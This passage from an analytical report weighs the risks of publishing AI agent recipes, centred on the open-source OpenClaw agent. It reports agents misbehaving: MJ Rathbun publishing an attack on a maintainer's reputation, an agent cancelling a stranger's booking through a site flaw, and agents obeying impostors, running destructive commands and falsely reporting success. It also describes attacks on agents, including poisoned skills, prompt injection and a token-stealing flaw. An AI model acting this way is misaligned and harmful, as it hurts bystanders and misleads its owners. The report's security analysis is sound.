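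Fort draws the opposite conclusion about publishing. "You don't make software safer by hiding the tools that find its flaws," he writes. He argues that a defender can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, whereas an attacker has to both find the flaw and exploit it. If publicly available models are good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, publishing a method for finding flaws should help defenders more than attackers. The argument is weaker against a skilled criminal, who can write the exploit without a model's help once a model has found the flaw.

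AISLE also released much less than it sells. Fort says nano-analyzer would probably miss many of the more complicated flaws that AISLE has found, and that no model he tried in it detected some of the company's past discoveries in OpenSSL. He counts the security expertise behind "the system" and the trust of the software's maintainers as part of it, and someone who copies the 1,700 lines of released code gets neither.

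The evidence supports each side on a different task. The model was the main limit on developing exploits in April 2026, and restricting it made sense. A public scaffold and a cheap model were enough to discover some real flaws, provided somebody sorted through the false alarms. Nobody has published a test comparing Mythos Preview with a small model using the same scaffold, code, budget and hours of human review, so the size of the gap between them at discovery is unknown.

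### How long a restriction protects

Anthropic did not expect the restriction to last, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and they contain no defenders.

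AISI warns against counting its figure of 4 to 7 months forward from 7 April, which would give a date between early August and early November 2026. The figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. A rough correction is to add the 7 months by which Epoch estimates the model was ahead of trend. If open models keep following the old trend with the same lag, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. With Epoch's full range of 3 to 13 months, the window runs from November 2026 to December 2027. Even that range is too precise, because the two organisations used different tests.

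A later test supports the longer estimates, at least for exploits. AISI and its American counterpart evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was the best open-weight model yet on offensive tasks but far behind the leading American ones. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to build exploits.

The protection gained by restricting one model can end sooner if other companies release closed models with similar abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and OpenAI made it generally available with safeguards. Epoch still rates the April version of Mythos Preview as much better at exploits. By the summer, the American government was restricting such models itself.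 Axios reports that the government shut down access to Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, before allowing a limited return, and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview.

Publishing a recipe doesn't change when an adequate open model appears, but it lets attackers use that model at once instead of first working out a method. Keeping a scaffold as simple as Anthropic's private would probably have gained little time, since other companies had already built similar ones. Imitators might need much longer to reproduce a harness like Cloudflare's or AISLE's private system.

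Defenders can use the same recipe while they wait. Carlini and colleagues found that people need time to learn these tools, and Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies without Mythos were finding plenty of vulnerabilities with older models. Defenders then have to fix the flaws they find. Anthropic's policy is to publish the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it. For flaws it reported in early April, that period ended in late August, and anyone who had not installed the fix by then was exposed to attackers who no longer needed a model to find the flaw.

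## Whether operational experience can be copied

Someone who copies a protocol doesn't get the experience its builder gained from months of running the agent, so some builders think copying is fairly harmless. In *Someone tried to steal our entire AI playbook*, Amos Bar Joseph describes a free-trial user who spent twenty minutes extracting the prompts, instructions and workflows of his start-up, Swan AI. He says the user got an accurate blueprint and that it didn't matter. He argues that good restaurants publish their recipes and people still pay for the cook's judgement.

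Bar Joseph and Fort, who counts security expertise as part of AISLE's system, are each describing the advantage of a product they sell. The argument is also about competition, where a slightly worse product loses customers. A criminal with a slightly worse agent may still empty somebody's bank account.

### Experience as a barrier and as a safeguard

The claim that a copier lacks experience can mean two things, and they lead to opposite conclusions about publishing.

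Experience may make an agent more capable. If so, a criminal who copies an inbox agent without its experience would get one that loses its place in long threads and misses half the bank statements. Publishing the protocol would then add less risk than the quality of the original agent suggests.

Experience may also make an agent safer. Anthropic (2026), answering a US government request for information on agent security, gives the example of an instruction to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The user means the messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every message that fits either. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it has stayed within its permissions. A builder who has seen this happen makes the agent list the messages before deleting them, while someone building a copy may learn to do this after losing a month of mail. If experience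 works this way, copies are more dangerous than the original, and the builder's good record is weak evidence that the copies are safe. Inexperienced people who installed OpenClaw also had accidents.

Inexperience can make criminals less effective and accidents more common at the same time, so its net effect on risk depends on the size of each change. In the invented example with ten thousand builders, each new builder added 1 unit of expected deliberate harm and 0.1 units of accidental harm. Suppose those figures describe experienced people. If inexperience halves criminals' effectiveness, it removes 0.5 units of deliberate harm per new builder, and accidents would have to become six times as common to cancel that reduction. If it makes criminals only a tenth less effective, accidents would only have to double.

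The smaller figure is plausible for bulk crime, because a thief who runs an agent over a thousand stolen mailboxes can tolerate 300 failures. Inexperience is a better barrier against attacks that get only one attempt, for instance because the victim would notice a failure.

Anthropic has treated experience as a safeguard. It first released Claude in Chrome, an agent that browses the web, to about a thousand subscribers of its Max plan, because it wanted its most experienced users to try the agent before others did. Paying for an expensive plan is at best a rough sign of experience. Anthropic then used what it learned from these users to build safeguards before opening the product to all paying users. Anyone who had copied the agent on its first day would have had the capability without those later safeguards.

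### Lasers, bombs and germs

Sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that is hard to write down and that people pass on through practice and contact. Their studies of older technologies mostly support the idea that inexperience is a barrier.

Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) followed British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. Written descriptions were available, but Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from them alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser, and some attempts failed even with that contact. The written descriptions were not enough partly because successful builders didn't always know which of their own habits mattered, so they could not have put them in an article.

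Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar case about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The American designers they interviewed relied on judgement formed over years of designing and testing, for example about when to trust a computer's prediction. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if such people retired without training successors, the world could partly lose the ability to make the weapons. They also pointed out that the Soviet Union and Britain each needed years to build a bomb, even though the Soviet Union had spies' reports on the American one and Britain had scientists who had worked on it.

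In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared biological weapons programmes run by several governments and by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She concluded that obtaining materials and written instructions was less of an obstacle than keeping skilled people together and getting them to share what they knew. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed.

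These cases should reassure a publisher somewhat, but less than people sometimes assume. The Soviet Union and Britain both got the bomb, so the barrier only delayed them. The knowledge was also partly manual and visual skill, which a laser laboratory couldn't quickly copy from its best technician, and each attempt took weeks or months. An agent already works in text. Its scaffold can log every step, and if the agent or its builder writes a lesson into a file, ten thousand people can have an identical copy within minutes.

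Builders put some of their experience into such files and some into the scaffold's code. The rest stays with the people who watch the agent. Researchers have tested all three, with different results.

### Experience in a file

The best test of written experience is *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for skill files with 87 tasks from fields such as finance, office work, natural science and computer security. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour. Each comes with skill files containing general advice for that kind of problem, and reviewers rejected files that gave away the answer. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, three times without the files and three times with them, and an automatic test marked each result.

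The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On the seven security tasks, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%, though seven tasks are too few for a firm estimate.

In one task, agents had to find flood-prone places in American river data. Without the skill file, they made up their own statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With the file, which named the method American government hydrologists use and the software functions for it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. A hydrologist would have learned this in training or on the job, but it fits in a short document.

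Li and colleagues call the files "curated", which leaves open whether people wrote them. Contributors drew them from public collections or from their own professional knowledge. The project used an AI-text detector and human reviewers to check that people had written the task instructions, but it did not check the skill files this way. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen written advice works, whoever wrote it.

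The benchmark also tests agents under favorable conditions. Its skill files averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the project's quality score, compared with 6.2 for public skill files in general. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance on the same benchmark drops substantially when agents have to choose which skills to load, and drops again when irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000 are mixed in with the good ones. Someone who copies skill files but can't tell good advice from bad still lacks something an experienced builder has.

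Writing everything down doesn't seem to solve this. The five tasks with the longest documentation files gained only 0.7 points, while tasks with short or medium-length files gained about 20. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the files, often because the files set out a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked. Knowing what to leave out may be the hardest part of experience to copy.

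### Agents that write their own lessons

If agents could write equally good skill files themselves, someone copying an agent would hardly need the builder's files. Li and colleagues tested this on three of their combinations. One agent looked at the task and wrote skill files without solving it, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with those files.

| Scaffold and model | No skill files | Agent's own files | Curated files |
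|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own files than with none. Bad advice explains only part of this. Li and colleagues read a sample of runs and found that in ten of the twelve runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the files. In Claude Code, writing the files sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task. In one run where the agent did use its own advice, the file contained a firm statement that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agent calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated file included a warning against that assumption, although Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too.

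The size of the loss is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, cites an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. A more basic problem with treating this as a test of experience is that the agents had never tried the task, so they had no experience to record. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) notes, they wrote their files after seeing the task and used them straight away.

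Agents do much better when they can try, fail and revise. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted a task, studied the record of what went wrong and rewrote the skill file, up to four times per file. A separate reviewer agent rejected changes that made no real difference. GPT-6 Luna in Codex succeeded on 60.7% of 83 SkillsBench tasks with the resulting files, compared with 56.4% with the curated files. Tao and colleagues were testing their own method, and a gap of about four points is modest. The figures also can't be compared with those in the table, because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026). But a copier who can score results automatically may be able to replace a good deal of the builder's experience with computing time.

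People who copy an open protocol can probably gain the experience that makes an agent effective sooner than the experience that makes it safe. A thief can see at once whether an agent's stolen password works, and can use thousands of such attempts to improve the agent. But the owner of an agent that manages email may not find out for months, if ever, that it forwarded a private message.

Learning on the job is less reliable than learning from repeated practice. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) tested two methods in which an agent writes notes after each task and consults them later. The agents worked through three sets of web-browsing tasks, and the researchers repeated each sequence three times. Note-taking made results less consistent in 17 of 24 comparisons. On tasks involving the software site GitLab, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without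 notes and 7.8 points apart with one of the methods. Two people who start from the same recipe could therefore end up with noticeably different agents.

The order of the tasks mattered even more. In the usual order, which happens to begin with easy tasks, the better method raised success on the WebArena benchmark by 1.5 points, within the range of chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, success fell to 4.5 points below an agent with no notes. The notes often contained sensible advice that didn't apply, such as recommending a programming interface to an agent that could only use a browser. Clearer instructions and better feedback recovered 31% of the loss. The loss occurred even though Ye and colleagues told the agents truthfully whether each task had succeeded, which an agent at work often can't know.

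Anthropic describes the same fault as a security problem. An agent may save a mistaken inference and treat it as settled, and an attacker can plant one. Anyone who copies such an agent with its memory also copies the mistake.

One proposal would make this kind of inheritance routine. Larsson's *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (2026) describes an "Agent Legacy Mode" in which an agent about to be retired writes a "testament" for its successor. In its example, an invoice agent records which supplier always sends badly formed tax fields, along with problems it never solved. The testament is meant to preserve what an agent has learned, which is often lost when somebody shuts it down. A checksum can show that nobody has altered the testament, but not that its lessons are true. AITLP is one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets many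 internet standards. No working group has adopted it, and its stated expiry date was 5 October 2026. If a builder published testaments together with a recipe, anyone copying the recipe would also get much of the experience it is supposed to lack.

### Experience in the scaffold's code

Builders also add what they learn to the scaffold with each release. If this made agents steadily more capable, old versions would fall behind, and a builder could limit the danger by publishing only those.

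*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code CLI, an open-source coding agent. Each release used the same model and attempted the same 50 software repairs twice, for 3,500 runs in total. Releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks. Scores showed no statistically significant upward trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score.

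Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. One release appeared a day after its predecessor, solved the same 26% of tasks and used 52% more tokens. The changes behind such jumps had passed all the project's automated tests, which checked whether the code ran and not how well the agent worked. Months of work on an agent don't produce useful experience if nobody measures how well it works.

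The study could have missed a small improvement. Two runs of the same release gave the same result on 87.7% of tasks, which implies that chance typically moved a release's average score by about 2.5 points. Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, a wider spread than chance would usually produce, so some releases were probably better than others. However, newer releases were not consistently better. The study also covers only one agent, one model and one kind of work. Later releases may have become easier to use or less prone to accidents, which the benchmark did not measure.

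For capability, though, the result counts against the idea that experience builds up in a scaffold until copiers can't catch up. It fits Liu and Han's finding that competent coding scaffolds perform similarly. Someone who copied an early release of Qwen Code would have lost little in success rate and saved money.

### Experience in the person watching

The experience people carry themselves is the hardest to copy, and the evidence about it concerns safety more than capability. In early 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent approve its own. According to Blockchain News, new users let it approve all its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns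 compared with 5% for new users.

One explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. A beginner who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in. Recognizing trouble takes operational experience, which a published protocol leaves out.

The figures don't show that the experienced users were safer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the rise in interruptions as small. People who reach 750 sessions presumably kept using the product because they liked it, and they may use it for different work than other users do. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study's text, includes Anthropic's caution that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to their taste.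 Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December while success on the hardest tasks doubled, which could be due to better models, better users or both.

The rate of interruptions is a poor measure of safety. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, found that people interrupted at about the same rate whether they shared the programming with the agent or left it all to the agent. But the work introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines when they left it all to the agent, compared with 0.15 when they shared it and 0.12 when people programmed alone.

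Experience can also make people careless. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by agents and found that they approved more and asked for fewer changes over time. They also took longer over each review, but perhaps only because more work was waiting. Better code from the agents could explain some of the extra approvals. Permission prompts may pose a similar problem, since people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) says researchers know little about whether developers who understand security risks approve an agent's actions more carefully.

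So experience isn't a dependable safeguard even for the people who have it, and they would find it hard to pass on. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes what developers do as a set of "ad-hoc evolving practices" that begins with configuring the agent and planning the work. A published recipe can include the configuration, but an experienced builder's settings may well approve every action automatically, because the builder is used to watching the agent and knows when to stop it. A beginner who copies those settings gives the agent the same freedom without knowing what to watch for.

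## What happened when OpenClaw was copied widely

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history, according to the company's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. It is the largest test so far of what happens when anyone can copy an agent recipe, including people who have never run an agent.

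OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and receives instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat service. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes its central program, the gateway, which passes messages between the chat services, the language model and the machine. The model can output requests to run commands, edit files or operate a web browser. Text files hold the agent's instructions, personality and memory, and the agent can rewrite them. The agent can also load skill files from a public registry called ClawHub.

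OpenClaw users supply a machine (an old laptop, a Mac Mini or a server rented for $5), a connection to a model provider, and access to whatever the agent will manage, according to Cruz's report for the security company Bitsight, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. The software is free, but they pay for the model.

Steinberger launched the program as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw about three days later.

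### How many copies there were

OpenClaw had more than 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks and about 388,000 by 26 August. It also had 81,000 forks, which are copies of the code kept on GitHub. Neither count measures how many people ran the program, because people can star or fork it without running it, and they don't need to fork it to run it.

Figures from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January, are also unreliable. The site had 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, but the security company Tenable, whose researcher went undercover there, found no easy way to tell agents from spam bots or from people pretending to be agents. An early study from Tsinghua University estimated that people pretending to be agents produced 54% of the activity.

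Security companies counted only the copies that a stranger could reach over the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the title of the program's control page, while Cruz scanned the network port that OpenClaw uses every day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports SecurityScorecard's count. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a post on the security blog CyberDesserts, gives a later SecurityScorecard figure and one from the blog's own search. The highest figure comes from Etay Maor of Cato Networks, who looked it up during a VentureBeat interview that Claw Times reposted.

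| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Method | Reachable copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Title of the control page, under the two older names | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Daily scans, adding up every distinct copy seen | More than 30,000 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Its own internet scans | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses |
| February, at the peak | SecurityScorecard | Recognising the program by how it responds | 135,000 |
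| Late March | Maor | A live Censys search during an interview | Almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | A published Censys query for copies that had just responded | 63,070 |

Maor and CyberDesserts used the same search engine in the same month, but Maor's figure was about eight times as high. CyberDesserts published its query and counted only machines that had responded since the previous day, so its figure is safer to rely on. Maor may have used a looser search. His figure has spread anyway, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats it alongside a much smaller count of just over 15,000 copies that attackers could take over through known flaws.

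Internet scans miss copies that accept connections only from their own machine, so these figures don't measure how many people run OpenClaw, and nobody can say what percentage of users left their agents open. A reachable copy isn't necessarily open to everyone, since Censys found that most of the ones it saw still required a secret token.

### Agents left open to the internet

Censys and Cruz, who examined OpenClaw themselves, report that it accepted only local connections by default. During setup, users chose where it should accept connections, and someone who wanted to reach the agent from a phone might choose every network. OpenClaw then blocked the insecure connection, but its error message included the name of a setting that would turn off the check, and many users turned it off. SiliconANGLE (2026) instead blamed the default settings, saying that OpenClaw was accessible from the public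 internet unless the user restricted it.

OpenClaw required a password or token at that point, but it accepted the single letter "a". Versions from before its final name change could run without authentication, and some people kept installing them.

The operators therefore chose to open their gateways, and lenient settings made this easy. Steinberger had warned that "most non-techies should not install this", and the installer also displayed a stern warning, but tens of thousands of people went ahead anyway. Publication mattered because it gave them a program to misconfigure. A closed product running on its developer's servers would have prevented nearly all of these exposures, since its customers would have had no gateway to open.

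Attackers looked for open copies. Cruz quotes someone who set up a decoy and received the first probes within minutes. Some commands sent to the decoy matched functions in OpenClaw's code so closely that the decoy's owner concluded, "They've read the source." An attacker could learn many of the same commands by installing a closed program and watching its traffic, but reading the code is easier.

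The damage is harder to establish. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, describes a researcher who found hundreds of open control pages on 25 January, read stored passwords and gained full control inside the container where an agent ran. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 copies it found, about 1.4%, to earlier breach activity. The machines running those copies may have had other weaknesses, so this doesn't prove that anybody broke in through OpenClaw.

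### The one-click flaw

Careful users were also at risk. Until the end of January, OpenClaw had a flaw, publicly listed as CVE-2026-25253, that let an attacker take over an agent if its owner visited a malicious web page. OpenClaw's control page connected to an address supplied by the attacker and sent the owner's token there. With that token, the attacker could turn off confirmation requests and run commands on the owner's machine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that this worked even on copies that accepted only local connections, because the owner's browser made the connection.

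This flaw was a programming mistake that did not involve the model or the operators, and a company could make the same mistake in a closed product. But because the code was public, depthfirst, a company that sells automated code auditing, could audit it without being asked. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how the company found the central error by tracing how data moved through several files. Another person found and reported the same flaw.

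Hive Pro, a security vendor, dates the first disclosure to 26 January, and The Hacker News (2026) dates the corrected version to 30 January, so the repair apparently took only four days. The new version prompts the owner before connecting to an unfamiliar address.

Getting people to install the patched release took longer. In February, Techzine reported that most of the copies researchers could identify were running older versions, even though the release also fixed two other serious flaws. OpenClaw had no central way to update every copy, which is the problem of spreading fixes that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. Publication helped people find the flaw and fix the code, but a hosted product could have protected its users sooner.

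When OpenClaw is fixed, users of products derived from it must also wait for the makers of those products to adopt the fix. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attempted attacks on one such product, QClaw, succeeded, though some of QClaw's weaknesses may not come from OpenClaw.

### Skills written by strangers

A skill gives the agent instructions that it treats as coming from a trusted source. On 26 January, researchers demonstrated the danger with a poisoned skill on the public registry. The skill could run code on the user's machine, and MITRE says it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. The researchers had exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, so that figure may not reflect 4,000 real users.

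Criminals soon did the same. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious software, found 14 fake skills uploaded to ClawHub within days. They posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency and infected the user's computer. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, linked to a report by the security company Koi whose title puts the number of malicious skills at 341. CyberDesserts cites Snyk, another security company, which found a risk of prompt injection in 36% of the available skills. But a skill that an attacker could exploit isn't necessarily malicious, and may just be badly written.

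Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that carried out a two-stage attack entirely through text that the model read, so OpenClaw's filter for dangerous commands had nothing to check.

A registry that let strangers upload instructions with little vetting was a more direct cause of this than the publication of OpenClaw's code. Publishing the code contributed indirectly by making compatible skills easy to write, and OpenClaw's popularity gave criminals many potential victims. A closed agent that loaded skills from a similar registry would have the same problem, and an open agent could avoid much of it if its registry were carefully vetted.

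### The deleted inbox

Some accidents happened without an attacker or a bad skill. In early 2026 a safety director at Meta reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted their inbox. A safety director presumably knows a lot about how AI systems fail, but that isn't the same as having experience with a particular agent and mailbox.

The agent could delete the mail because it had access to it, and it made a mistake while using that access. Publication contributed only by making OpenClaw available to install. A closed email agent with permission to delete messages could make the same mistake. The damage would depend on whether the agent had to ask first and whether the user could undo the deletion.

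According to depthfirst, OpenClaw asked users by default before running dangerous commands, but MITRE's report of 9 February lists destructive operations that needed no approval. Both could be right, since a check on commands may not cover every action that a connected email service allows.

The project made its agents easier to interrupt. According to OpenClaw's release notes, a test release in late February expanded the list of phrases that make an agent stop to include "please stop", equivalents in several other languages, and phrases with trailing punctuation, such as "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The notes don't include a reason for the change, which helps only if someone is watching when the agent goes wrong.

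### MJ Rathbun

An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun is best known for harming someone who had never installed it. In February 2026, the agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change. The agent researched him, then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his reputation. It later published an apology but left the attack online.

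The person running the agent eventually came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account of the case on The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's statement, which describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent was meant to find bugs, fix them, submit the changes and blog about its work. It scheduled almost all of this itself.

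The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied requesting the attack or reading it before publication. The operator says that when the agent reported the angry reactions, the only response was "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared, and the operator didn't explain why.

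The operator ran the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data away from it. This is sound security practice, but it did not protect Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

The agent's personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an "asshole". The file described the second instruction as the only real rule. Shambaugh points out that the file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. OpenClaw's default version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

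All of this depends on an anonymous person's account. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. These are only his estimates, and he was the target of the attack. The evidence that the agent acted without direction includes research that happened too quickly for a person to have done it by hand, and 59 hours of continuous activity that covered the code change, the attack and the apology.

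If the operator's account is true, neglect was the main cause. The operator let an agent with a belligerent personality publish whatever it wrote, and the models complied. OpenClaw made this neglect easy by supplying the scheduling and the editable personality file. A determined experimenter could have assembled something similar without OpenClaw, since the agent published its posts through GitHub's ordinary command-line tool, but a less determined one might not have bothered.

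A closed product could have provided oversight that safer default settings could not. If one company had run both the agent and its model, it could have seen the rejected code, the research on Shambaugh and the finished attack, and it could have closed the account if it had noticed the problem. Freedom to switch models is one of the main attractions of an open scaffold, but in this case it left only the operator with a complete view.

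A smaller case in August shows that a closed model doesn't guarantee good behaviour inside an open scaffold. An Australian man asked his agent, OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6, to book him into a class. The agent discovered that the booking site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on the waiting list, and "it actually went through", it reported in a message quoted in Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026). Its user moved up from fourth place to third. The site's flaw was inexcusable, but the agent harmed a stranger by exploiting it. The same model could have done this in a closed scaffold unless the scaffold's developer had added a check on such actions.

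### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) offers a more systematic look at agents' behavior than news stories, which cover only the incidents that someone reports. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers worked with OpenClaw agents and tried to make them fail. Of the six agents named in the paper, four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and email account, and access to a Discord server.

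Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which agents failed. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Some accepted an impostor as their owner, got stuck in loops that wasted resources, or passed unsafe habits and libellous claims on to other agents. One researcher asked an agent to keep a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported success when they had not done the task.

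They also behaved safely in five other cases:

- One recognised a malicious instruction broadcast to the agents.
- One refused to help forge the sender of an email.
- One was willing to use a data service but would not tamper directly with the underlying files.
- One resisted a researcher's attempt to manipulate it.
- In the last case, agents consulted each other about suspicious requests to see their configuration files.

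The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers were looking for failures, and one was enough for a case study. They had also given the agents unrestricted access to the command line, with administrator rights in some cases. That is a harsh test of OpenClaw, though many hobbyists may have given their agents as much freedom.

These failures happened because the models misjudged whose orders to follow and how drastic a response should be, and the setup let their mistakes take effect immediately. Suwansathit and colleagues found a related weakness in OpenClaw's code, which often identified people on chat services by details that users could change, such as a display name. A closed product with verified accounts could fix that fairly easily, but it would have more trouble with a model that reports a job as finished when it isn't.

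The agents were also less independent than Rathbun's reputation suggests. They rarely used OpenClaw's features for working unprompted and kept asking people for instructions, even when told to act on their own. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the researchers had to help with basic installation. Anyone who set up a copy in February 2026 expecting it to work on its own would often have been disappointed. Both the models and OpenClaw have improved since, so today's copies may need less help.

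Shapira and colleagues could run this experiment because OpenClaw was open. They chose the models, controlled the machines, read the agents' memory files and published the full chat logs. Researchers would need a company's permission to get that much access to a closed agent.

### What outsiders found and repaired

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, people filed 470 security advisories, each describing a vulnerability in OpenClaw. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Another 150 arrived by the end of that month, while the project was still adding fixes for the first group, and 247 more followed by mid-April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 advisories by 15 May and identifies the code change that fixed the flaw for all but 130. Those 130 may also have fixes that the paper's search missed.

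Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 by the part of the program they affected.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Filter for dangerous commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Launching of tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
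| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

Most of these advisories describe ordinary software flaws, so the usual argument for disclosure applies to them. The 11 advisories about the text the model reads probably understate the danger from such text, because no single change to the code stops a malicious email from misleading a model.

Hundreds of repairs also don't make the design safe. Suwansathit and colleagues found that each part of OpenClaw decided separately whom to trust, so an attacker could combine weaknesses in several parts, and repairing one part wouldn't necessarily stop the next combination. The command filter had a similar problem because it tried to recognise dangerous commands from their text, and people kept finding new ways to write the same command.

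The large number of advisories doesn't prove that OpenClaw was less secure than closed agents, because it attracted an unusual number of researchers and outsiders can't audit a closed agent's code in the same way. But the fixes came after hundreds of thousands of people had noticed the project and tens of thousands had put copies on the internet. A private audit before publication could have caught some of the same flaws without exposing anyone, though a weekend project might not have been able to attract or pay for one.

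### Official warnings and the project in late 2026

In February, Belgium's national cybersecurity centre warned of serious flaws in OpenClaw. Thailand also issued an official warning. On 11 March, Chinese authorities restricted state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by CyberDesserts. Bank employees had to declare existing installations, and the restrictions also covered personal phones connected to company networks.

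Other officials in China were encouraging its use. Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw. At the end of March, about half of the 63,070 copies that CyberDesserts counted were on the cloud services of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and the restrictions had never covered most of their users.

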